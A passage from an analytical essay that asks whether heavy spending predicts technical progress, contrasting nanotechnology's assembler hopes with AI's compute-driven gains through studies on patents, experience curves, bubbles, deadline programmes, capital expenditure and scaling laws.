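1. They use a voltage to knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms.
2. Away from that site, they knock the iodine off the molecule.
3. They line the molecule up with the site and switch the voltage off.
4. They push the chip and the molecule together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time, until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
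5. They pull back. The bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair stays on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The group drew an X from nine carbon pairs. It also added a second pair on top of the first to make a four-carbon chain, then built two such chains side by side. The four steps of that last sequence succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time, so about 70% of attempts would complete all four. At the overall success rate, about 54% of attempts to place nine pairs in a row would have no errors.

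An error rate of nearly 7% is more than 60 billion times the one in a trillion that Drexler wanted. This kind of number was missing in 2006, and researchers can now track it from year to year.

The companion paper shows how much the choice of tool matters. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. It often pulled out a silicon atom instead, so the group could seldom plan more than about five steps. The researchers then replaced the germanium atom with carbon and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at a warmer 77 degrees above absolute zero, though 163 successes in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. With the new tool, they removed patterns of about ten atoms and could pick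 up stray silicon atoms, an early form of error correction.

The results partly support both sides of the old debate. Contrary to Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, the first tool released its carbon, even though a simple calculation of bond strengths slightly favoured the carbon staying on the tool. A more detailed simulation agreed with the experiment. But each reaction needed its own carefully designed molecule, and the researchers have shown only a few reactions, so Smalley's doubt about how many could be done this way still stands. Damian Allis, a chemist at the company, said he had worked on the theory for more than 22 years before he could report such experiments, according to Future Timeline (2026).

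These machines are far from an assembler. Each molecule places its carbon once, and the researchers then move to a new molecule, so they have not shown a tool that can be reloaded. Their largest structures have fewer than 20 added atoms, and nothing they have made helps to build the next tool.

The United States also has a public effort. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules to make custom materials. This addresses the slowness of working by hand, but arranging molecules on a surface is easier than bonding them into a solid object.

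The other route uses the chemistry of life. In 2006 Paul Rothemund, at Caltech, showed that about 200 short strands of DNA could fold one long strand into almost any flat shape, a method called DNA origami. Each short strand sticks to two or more chosen places on the long one and pulls them together. Billions of copies form at once in a test tube, which no microscope can match, but the products are soft, and the method positions pieces of DNA but can't control arbitrary chemical bonds. Proteins can carry out chemical reactions, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new ones on a computer.

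Ventura (2026) counts these methods, along with artificial molecular machines and robotic laboratories, as foundations for Drexler's vision in *Engines of Creation at 40*, but calls the factory itself a long-term goal. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an anonymous digest of the field, lists new rules for folding DNA faster and with fewer failures. This route has progressed, but nobody has used DNA or proteins to make the stiff, dry machinery that Drexler expected to follow.

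### Did the science succeed while its image failed?

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* argues that the public picture of tiny machines was wrong, but that this did little harm because the useful chemistry never depended on it. Companies dropped the word "nano" and kept selling the products, while steady public funding gave the science time to develop. Harper, an industry insider, reaches much the same view, writing that the "investment bubble failed" and the useful parts became tools, materials and supply chains.

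There is plenty of evidence for this, but both accounts are generous to the field. Harper recalls that Cientifica warned in 2003 against treating nanotechnology as a single market. He says less about its 2007 paper, in which Cientifica forecast that this market would reach $2.95 trillion by 2015, as Nanowerk noted. The essay credits quantum-dot research with OLED screens, but these screens use light-emitting organic molecules that Kodak chemists developed in the 1980s.

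The larger problem is that nanotechnology was defined by size, so it included much of chemistry, materials science, electronics and medicine, and some of that work was bound to produce something valuable in 25 years. Lipid nanoparticles and small transistors would have been successes even if nobody had called them nanotechnology. To show that the boom succeeded, researchers would have to compare these fields with similar ones that did not get the money, and nobody seems to have done so.

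The essay is also too quick to dismiss the image of placing atoms like building blocks. It argues that this does not work and that control at this scale has to come through chemistry. The Ottawa group combined the two approaches, using a machine to position molecules that a chemist had designed. That is a small version of what Drexler described, and it came 40 years after his book.

### A forecast from 2005

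Suppose a forecaster in 2005 had taken that year's $9.6 billion as a sign that assemblers were coming, and had raised their estimate of the chance of one within ten years from 20% to 33%. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

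| Forecast made in 2005 | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler by 2015, trusting the spending | 33% | 0.11 |
| Assembler by 2015, ignoring the spending | 20% | 0.04 |
| Assembler by 2015, noticing the missing experiments | 3% | 0.001 |
| $1 trillion market by 2015, judged by Lux's count | 80% | 0.04 |
| $1 trillion market by 2015, judged by sales of nanotechnology alone | 80% | 0.64 |

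The probabilities are illustrative, but the order of the first three rows would be the same for any forecaster who raised the odds because of the investment. The last two rows show that the same market forecast could look good or terrible depending on whose count was used.

A forecaster who predicted only that useful products would appear would have been almost entirely right, and would not have needed the spending figures, because Lux was already counting $30 billion of such goods. The spending totals also would not have helped to identify which technologies would succeed. In 2005, nanotube factories were a fashionable investment, while the lipids later used in billions of vaccine doses were a specialist problem in drug delivery.

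## In other technologies, does more spending bring faster progress?

Nanotechnology is not unusual, since the technologies that attract the most inventive effort improve only slightly faster than the rest, if at all. Money can still matter within a single technology. Chipmakers have needed a fast-growing research effort just to keep progress steady, and some expensive government programmes have reached difficult goals on time. These programmes mostly began with known science and a way to measure how far they had to go.

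### Do the technologies with the most patents improve fastest?

Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent years measuring how fast technologies improve. He and his colleagues choose a measure of performance for each one, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, and track it over decades. Performance usually grows exponentially, so a single number, k, can describe each technology:

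**performance after t years = starting performance × e^(kt)**

*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) compared 28 technologies. Their rates of improvement, k, ranged from 0.03 to 0.65, which means performance doubled about every 23 years in the slowest and about every 13 months in the fastest.

They used the number of US patents as a proxy for effort, because companies that spend more on research tend to produce more patents. For each technology, they counted the patents that examiners had filed under both a relevant US category and a relevant international one. The totals ranged from 154 to 149,491.

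Across 28 technologies, Benson and Magee found a correlation of 0.33 between a technology's patent count and its rate of improvement, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 8.5% of the time, so they did not count the result as statistically significant. But the sample is too small to show that effort doesn't matter, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.6.

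Early citations predicted progress much better. Technologies whose patents were often cited by later patents within three years of publication tended to improve quickly, with a correlation of 0.76. Benson and Magee don't think that citations cause progress. They suggest that every field can draw on the same growing stock of inventions and scientific discoveries, but some fields are better at turning them into improvements.

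Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended the comparison to 1,757 technologies covering 97% of the US patents they examined. They estimated that the average technology improves by 19% a year and that more than 80% improve by less than 25%. The number of patents in a technology explained only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. The relationship was statistically significant but small, and 10,000 extra patents were associated with an improvement rate about 4.5 percentage points higher. Fields with similar numbers of patents could improve at very different rates. Software for managing computer networks, the fifth-largest field with about 65,000 patents, improved by an estimated 229% a year, while the use of enzymes to make and detect biological molecules, the sixth-largest with about 59,000, improved by an estimated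 5.6%.

The larger study is less conclusive than its size suggests. Singh and colleagues had measured rates of improvement for only 30 technologies. They estimated the others with a formula, fitted to those 30, that predicts a field's rate from how central its patents are in the network of patent citations. Their result therefore shows that patents in large fields aren't much more central, which is only indirect evidence that large fields don't improve faster.

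Neither study can show what would happen if a particular technology received more money. Companies and governments spend heavily on drugs because people want cures, even when the research is hard. Pharmaceuticals have more than 118,000 patents in the larger study and an estimated improvement rate of 7.1% a year, but progress might have been even slower with less money. The studies are better evidence about whether spending indicates how fast a technology is improving. Someone who knows only how much effort a field attracts knows very little about its rate of progress.

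The design of a technology may matter more. In some machines, the parts interact so closely that engineers can't change one without redesigning several others. In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) tested models in which a technology's rate of improvement is inversely proportional to the strength of these interactions, and reported that interactions slow progress. This may help explain why all of the 20 fastest fields in the larger study involve software, which programmers often write in modules they can change separately.

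### Experience curves and the problem of time

Patents measure research, but companies also improve a product by making it. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, described what economists now call an experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total made so far, doubles.

Suppose a factory has made 1,000 batteries, the latest of which cost $100, and the cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles. The 2,000th battery will cost $80 and the 4,000th will cost $64. After ten doublings, or about a million batteries, the cost will be about $11. Paying for extra production therefore seems to bring a predictable fall in cost.

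Because cumulative production grows as time passes, it is hard to separate their effects on cost. If cumulative production doubles every two years, a cost that falls by 20% with each doubling also falls by about 10.6% each year, and the record looks the same whether production or the passage of time is responsible. Scientific research outside the industry, better suppliers and advances in other industries could all lower costs over time, regardless of how much the factory makes.

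The two explanations predict different costs when a government pays for faster production. The table shows the predicted cost of the $100 battery ten years later.

| What lowers the cost | Production doubles every two years | Production doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Production | $33 | $11 |
| Time | $33 | $33 |

Most historical data can't show whether effort drives progress, because effort and performance have both grown exponentially. When that happens, performance appears to depend on effort even if neither affects the other. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) examines whether the mathematical relation between production and performance also holds for other measures of effort, including patents. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* reports that researchers tested formulas based on time and on production against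 records from many industries, and that both did well. That result supports extrapolating a trend, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to spend more.

Causation can also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Production in the Second World War is a cleaner test because governments ordered aircraft and ammunition to win the war, not because prices had fallen. Singh and colleagues cite a study of American military production in which experience and the passage of time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs. If that result holds more widely, paying for faster production does lower costs, but a forecaster who attributes the whole decline to production will expect about twice the actual benefit.

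Experience curves begin once somebody can make the product. A government that wants cheaper batteries can order more of them, but in 2005 nobody could have ordered a thousand molecular assemblers to bring down the price. Singh and colleagues also cite research showing that some technologies improved rapidly in the laboratory before any commercial production, so factory experience can't be the only cause of progress.

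### Steady progress can need a growing budget

Economists have measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at the same rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

**growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers**

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate has barely changed, research productivity must have fallen to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. If chipmakers cut their research back to its early-1970s size and productivity stayed at today's level, the next doubling would take about 36 years.

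Chip density therefore looks like a case where spending brings progress, at a rising cost. But Bloom and colleagues calculate research productivity by dividing growth by the number of researchers, which assumes that those researchers produced the growth. If some of that growth came from outside the industry and would have happened anyway, the calculation would still show falling productivity. So it can't establish how much faster chips would have improved with more researchers.

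Some economists also dispute what counts as falling productivity. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, points out that 25 doublings make a chip more than 30 million times as dense. The next doubling adds far more transistors than the first, so it isn't surprising that it takes more people. Kressel argues in an OECD book that density is only one measure of a better chip. Many researchers work on saving energy instead, and the calculation counts their work as effort but not as progress.

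Both objections have some merit, but they matter less to a forecaster whose target is a certain number of doublings away. That forecaster needs to know whether the research budget will keep growing.

Hiring more researchers at once also has diminishing returns. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which found that the diminishing returns were fairly strong. One cause, which economists call "stepping on toes", is that researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results. If the pace of discovery rose with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, quadrupling the researchers on a ten-year project would finish it in five years rather than two and a half, and double its total cost.

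### Do investors choose the best technologies?

A stock-market boom is a different kind of spending, and its causes have little to do with how good a technology is. Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 innovations to see what distinguished the ones that set off bubbles. They define a bubble as a rise and collapse in prices, accompanied by an influx of inexperienced investors and a persuasive story about the technology.

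Goldfarb and Kirsch found that a bubble was more likely when nobody knew which companies or business models would profit, when the public could buy shares in companies that depended on the technology, when a widely shared story gave investors similar expectations, and when many of those investors were novices. They say that a bubble may fail to form even when all four conditions are present. None of the conditions measures how useful the technology is or how soon it will work.

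In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps, which make light by passing a current between carbon rods. Wealthy local investors backed his company, and its shares seldom changed hands. In London, where a separate company sold Brush's system, the stock exchange accepted small companies and let traders settle every two weeks, so people could speculate with money they didn't have. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. That May, the London company lost £600,000 of its market value in three days.

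Both cities had the same lamps, but only London had a bubble. The crash may have delayed the technology in Britain. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, Parliament then passed a restrictive law, encouraged by gas companies, and London went without electric light into the 1890s while Paris and New York had it.

Goldfarb and Kirsch acknowledge that a single pair of cities can't prove the theory, but their other cases also show that booms are a poor guide to merit. They found no speculation around insulin, which transformed the treatment of diabetic children. Radio did have a boom, and shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. People listened to the radio throughout, so the share price was little indication of whether the technology worked.

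*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* found a closer connection. It examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and identified a bubble in the shares of the companies behind 73% of them. The bubbles were larger for more radical innovations, so a big boom may indicate something about a technology's importance. But the study looked for bubbles after companies had begun selling the innovations, when investors already knew that the technology worked. So the result offers little help in using a boom to predict whether a machine that doesn't exist yet will be built.

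Bubbles may help a technology by funding its development. In the same study, companies usually issued new shares during a bubble, and they raised more money in larger bubbles. *The Bubble Triangle*, a history of financial bubbles, cites the venture capitalist William Janeway's argument that several useful technologies would not have been developed without bubbles. But the money can also go to infrastructure that another technology soon replaces. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) gives the example of canals, many of which railways later made redundant.

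A crash is also an unreliable sign that a technology has failed. In Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who studies technology bubbles, says that British railway investors lost heavily in the 1840s but traffic kept growing.

### Programmes that set themselves a deadline

Government programmes offer a more direct test, because some of them promise a capability by a certain date. In the first four cases in the table, a government or its agency named the goal and the date before spending most of the money. The last two cases are inventions that had no speculative boom, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch, and we know when each was first made to work.

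| Case | Money | Date promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo programme | About $25 billion, 1961–1973 | End of 1969 | Astronauts landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969 |
| Human Genome Project | About $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | 2005 | Leaders declared the sequence complete in April 2003 |
| US magnetic fusion programme | $20 billion planned over 20 years from 1980; Congress supplied well under half | Demonstration power plant around 2000 | Still no fusion power plant in December 2026 |
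| Japan's Fifth Generation computers | About $400 million, 1982–1992 | Early 1990s | Fast specialised computers, but not the promised conversation and reasoning |
| Insulin | A small university project | None | Doctors treated the first patient in January 1922 |
| Laser | About $50,000 at the successful laboratory | None | Theodore Maiman operated one in May 1960 |

When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. But engineers could use Newton's laws to calculate how much speed a spacecraft needed, and a Soviet probe had already hit the Moon. Money was useful because NASA knew what to spend it on. The agency could divide the remaining work into steps, such as keeping astronauts alive for two weeks and joining two spacecraft in orbit, and test each one before attempting the landing.

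The Human Genome Project had an even clearer path. Frederick Sanger had published a workable method of reading DNA in 1977, and the human genome has about 3 billion letters, so the project's leaders could work out how far they were from finishing. The cost of reading one letter fell from about $10 at the start to less than 10 cents. Competition also seems to have helped. In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter announced a private effort, and the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003. The sequence declared complete in 2003 left out about 8% of the genome, which scientists didn't fill in until 2022.

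Fusion had a specific target too, and the basic nuclear physics was well known, but physicists couldn't reliably predict how the hot gas, or plasma, would behave in a larger machine. They measured progress by multiplying the plasma's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. This product rose about 10,000-fold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. The next step required a machine too expensive for most countries to build alone. Seven partners agreed in 2006 to build one, ITER, and expected it to start operating in about ten years. Their 2024 schedule put the start of research in 2034, and the cost had risen above €20 billion.

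Fusion is therefore a weak example of money failing to bring progress. The programme was far better funded than assembler research, but the United States never funded the plan on which it based its deadline. Fusion does show that a path with measurable steps isn't enough if each step costs much more than the last.

The Fifth Generation project shows how a technology can improve on a chosen measure without delivering what its funders wanted. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted computers that would reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Its researchers measured speed in logical inferences per second, and by 1992 their machines had reached roughly the lower end of the original target. But nobody knew how many inferences, or what knowledge, a computer needed to hold a conversation. Cheaper general-purpose computers were also catching up, and the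 ministry eventually offered the project's software free to anyone. AI's scaling laws raise a similar question about whether measurable gains lead to the capabilities people want.

The best-funded group in the race to build a laser lost. The US Defense Department gave a company called TRG about $1 million, more than three times what it had asked for, to develop Gordon Gould's design. Maiman, at Hughes Research Laboratories, finished first with about a twentieth of the money, using a ruby crystal that several experts had dismissed. More money can speed up improvements once somebody has found the right design. Until then, it pays for more attempts, and a small group may still make the right one.

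The programmes that met their deadlines had a precise target, science that already covered the main steps, and a way to measure how much work remained. Molecular assemblers had a fairly precise target but no measured error rates to track until 2026.

But these features don't guarantee success. In 1980 Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, with up to $20 billion at first, to help companies make fuel from coal and shale. The goal was to produce the equivalent of 2 million barrels of oil a day by 1992. Chemists had known for decades how to turn coal into liquid fuel, and progress was easy to measure in barrels. Then oil prices fell, the fuel became uncompetitive, and Congress closed the corporation with most of the money unspent.

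Few people now remember that programme, which illustrates the table's main weakness. Writers often cite Apollo because it worked, and fusion because its delays became a joke. Programmes that missed their dates without attracting attention, or met them and produced something dull, rarely appear in such lists. To estimate how often well-funded programmes deliver on time, a researcher would need to list every programme when its government announced it, then check each one at its deadline.

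## Does money buy capability in AI more directly than it did in nanotechnology?

Yes, because an AI company can turn money into computing, and AI systems have improved measurably as their developers used more of it. Molecular assemblers had no equivalent, because nobody knew of anything to buy that would bring a working one closer. AI spending is therefore a cause of progress. But forecasters can't use it to predict when AI will reach a particular capability, because nobody knows how much computing that capability requires.

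### How much the companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiled the figures from the companies' statements to investors.

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October | Spent from July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
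| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion | More than $210 billion |

Spending from July to September was 84% higher than a year earlier. Amazon and Google told investors to expect significantly more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about a trillion dollars that year.

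The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital expenditure since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026) from the research organisation Epoch AI. AI accounts for most of the growth, but the totals also include other spending. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital expenditure, and the rest covers items such as warehouses. Microsoft's finance chief said that about three-quarters of its quarterly spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, as 陆 reported in *微软最新财报出炉* (2026). Google put about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years, and the rest into data centres.

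The four companies are spending about $2 billion a day. At that rate, they spend more in 24 days than the NNI's cumulative total of nearly $47 billion since 2001. Adjusted for inflation, the NNI's total is roughly $60 billion, or about a month of the companies' spending. In about nine days they spend as much as Lux estimates the world spent on nanotechnology in 2012. The 2018 peak budget of the Department of Energy's programme on atomically precise manufacturing equals about 13 minutes of their spending.

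These comparisons are somewhat biased in AI's favor because the NNI paid mostly for research, while the companies are buying equipment they will use for years, often to sell services to customers.

### How much of the computing goes to research?

AI companies use computing mainly to run experiments that look for better methods, to train the models they release, and to run finished models for users, which is called inference. Experiments and training can make the next model more capable, while inference mostly earns money from the current one.

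The best information comes from the two leading start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing whose cost it spread over several years, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. In 2025 it divided its computing about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so about 60% of its computing bill went to making better models.

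Epoch AI found that OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent only a small part of their research money on the final training run, which produces the released model. A company at the frontier has many plausible directions to explore and must run expensive experiments to find out which ones work.

Most of the world's AI computing is also outside the frontier laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together had less than half of it at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, but roughly half of that went to its cloud business. Meta used many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

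If the five laboratories have less than half of the computing, and about half of theirs goes to research and training, then less than a quarter of the total is making frontier models more capable. This estimate is rough because the share for research and training is based mainly on OpenAI and Anthropic. But any reasonable correction would still leave AI spending on a larger scale than nanotechnology's. If only a tenth of the four companies' capital expenditure supported research and training, that would still be about $73 billion in 2026, more than the NNI's total even after adjusting for inflation.

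### From money to effective compute

Effective compute is the computing that goes into training a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a better algorithm halves the computing needed for a given result, a company that keeps using the same amount has doubled its effective compute. Three things make it grow:

**growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency**

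Suppose that each year a laboratory doubles its training budget, chips give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms triple what each unit of computing achieves. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 3, or 8.4, a year. If the budget stops growing, that factor falls to 1.4 × 3, or 4.2.

Current estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows the cost of training frontier models growing 3.5 times a year, and AI chip performance per dollar growing 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the dashboard's estimate that training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6.

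Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast it improves. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, an improvement of 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year in 2025. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware, and looking only at open models to remove the effect of competition on prices, they attributed an improvement of about 3 times a year to algorithms.

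The three estimates agree well, but they are not quite independent, since Gundlach and colleagues used Epoch AI's data and Amodei was guessing. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* addresses a different question, how quickly developers reduce the computing needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. One commenter thought 60× was too high but 3× too low. For the frontier, 3× is a reasonable middle value.

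The table puts these numbers into the formula. The fifth row uses a Goldman Sachs forecast, which Wang and Chen (2026) cite in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, that AI capital expenditure will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. That is growth of about 16% a year.

| Case | Spending | Computing per dollar | Algorithms | Effective compute, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2 | 1.4 | 3 | 8.4 |
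| Illustration, spending flat | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Frontier training costs | 3.5 | 1.49 | 3 | 15.6 |
| Four companies' capital expenditure over the past year | 1.84 | 1.49 | 3 | 8.2 |
| Goldman Sachs forecast to 2031 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Current estimates, spending flat | 1 | 1.49 | 3 | 4.5 |

Effective compute at the frontier doubles about four times a year. Increased spending accounts for about 1.8 of those doublings, better algorithms for 1.6 and better chips for 0.6. Spending is therefore the largest source of growth, but more than half of the growth would continue if budgets stayed flat.

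That last statement is probably too generous for a long freeze. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and a fixed budget would limit how many they could run. In the short run it is not generous enough, because a company that buys the same amount of hardware each year keeps adding to what it already has.

Frontier training costs have been able to grow much faster than capital expenditure because the leading laboratories have been taking a larger share of the world's computing. OpenAI quadrupled its computing in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the total at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the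 world builds data centres.

### Scaling laws

More computing would be worth little if it did not improve the models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the two were related, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text. The loss fell along a smooth curve:

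**loss ∝ C^(−0.05)**

C is the computing used in training. With this exponent, each doubling of computing cuts the loss by about 3.4%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 11%. This pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could train small models and predict how a much more expensive one would do.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the relation in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

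**loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28**

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The computing needed is roughly proportional to N × D. The 1.69 is a floor that more computing cannot lower, because text is never perfectly predictable.

The researchers' own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of about 1.94. With ten times the computing, split evenly between a larger model and more data, the loss falls to about 1.86. The tenfold increase cuts the gap between the loss and the formula's floor by less than a third.

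OpenAI tested the method on an expensive model, GPT-4. Its 2023 technical report showed that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing. Companies have published much less since then, so outsiders can't check the formula at today's scale. xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations to train, about 850 times as many as Chinchilla.

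According to Epoch AI, more computing and data have consistently led to better performance. But companies no longer get all of their gains from larger initial training runs, in which models learn from text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Companies train such models further after the initial run by rewarding them for reaching correct answers.

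This has loosened the link between the computing used in a model's final training run and the model's ability. OpenAI used less computing for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Its total spending on research computing still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Money still bought progress, but more of it went to experiments and further training, so a forecaster who tracked only the largest runs would have missed that progress.

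### What the computing has bought

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

The index has risen in a straight line while effective compute has doubled about four times a year. At 14 points a year, that is about 3.5 points per doubling. If that relation held and spending stopped growing, effective compute would double just over twice a year and the index would gain 7 or 8 points instead of 14. This estimate is crude because the compute trend covers a longer period than the index trend. The gap between 14 and 6 also suggests that money doesn't explain everything, since training compute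 had been growing at about the same rate for years before reasoning models appeared and a new method made the same kind of spending more productive.

The evaluation group METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that this length was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, having doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the best model a year later would have managed a little under three hours. In February 2026, METR estimated more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide margin of error because few of its test tasks took people that long.

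The Remote Labor Index comes closest to the usual definitions of transformative AI. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

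Nanotechnology had no such curve for assemblers. A weak AI system can attempt the same freelance project as a strong one, even if it does it badly, so researchers can score both and track improvement. Assembler researchers had no success rate to plot until a machine could repeat at least part of an assembler's working cycle, and the Ottawa group published the first success rate for placing carbon only in 2026.

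An AI laboratory knows what to buy with an extra billion dollars. In 2005, a laboratory trying to build a molecular assembler could have bought more microscopes, but researchers still lacked the tool molecules and proven reactions needed to build one with them.

Chipmaking, the part of nanotechnology that did improve along a reliable curve, now supplies the growth in computing per dollar, one of the terms in AI's formula.

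### Will more money keep working?

#### The tests may be measuring the wrong thing

Sarma and colleagues point out that the best models often score close to the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years, after which the tests can no longer distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into training data, so a model can score well on problems it has already seen. A company could therefore spend heavily, post rising scores and still be no nearer to a system that can do most jobs.

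The Remote Labor Index is a partial answer, because its tasks are ordinary paid work and people judge the results. It covers only projects that a client can hand to a freelancer over the internet, which leaves out physical work and jobs that depend on knowing an organisation for years, so a score of 41% does not mean that AI can do 41% of the work in the economy. The index is still much better evidence than nanotechnology's backers had, since their trillion-dollar sales figures did not measure what any machine could do.

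#### Each step costs more than the last

The scaling laws themselves predict diminishing returns. Each doubling of computing brings a similar gain but takes twice as much computing as the last. Steady progress therefore requires budgets that keep multiplying, much as chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep up with Moore's law.

Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI computing, keeping their computing growth at 4 times a year would require capital expenditure to grow about 2.7 times a year, assuming chips improve by 1.49 times a year. Starting from a trillion dollars in 2027, spending would pass $50 trillion in 2031, nearly half of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

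By that argument, the present pace can't last over the long run, but progress can continue. Epoch AI doesn't expect a sudden stop, because chips would go on improving and companies could still train new models with a fixed amount of computing. Under the formula, effective compute would still grow by up to 4.5 times a year on a flat budget. Computing is therefore likely to grow faster over the next few years than in the years after them, unless AI changes the economy first.

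#### Chips and electricity may run short

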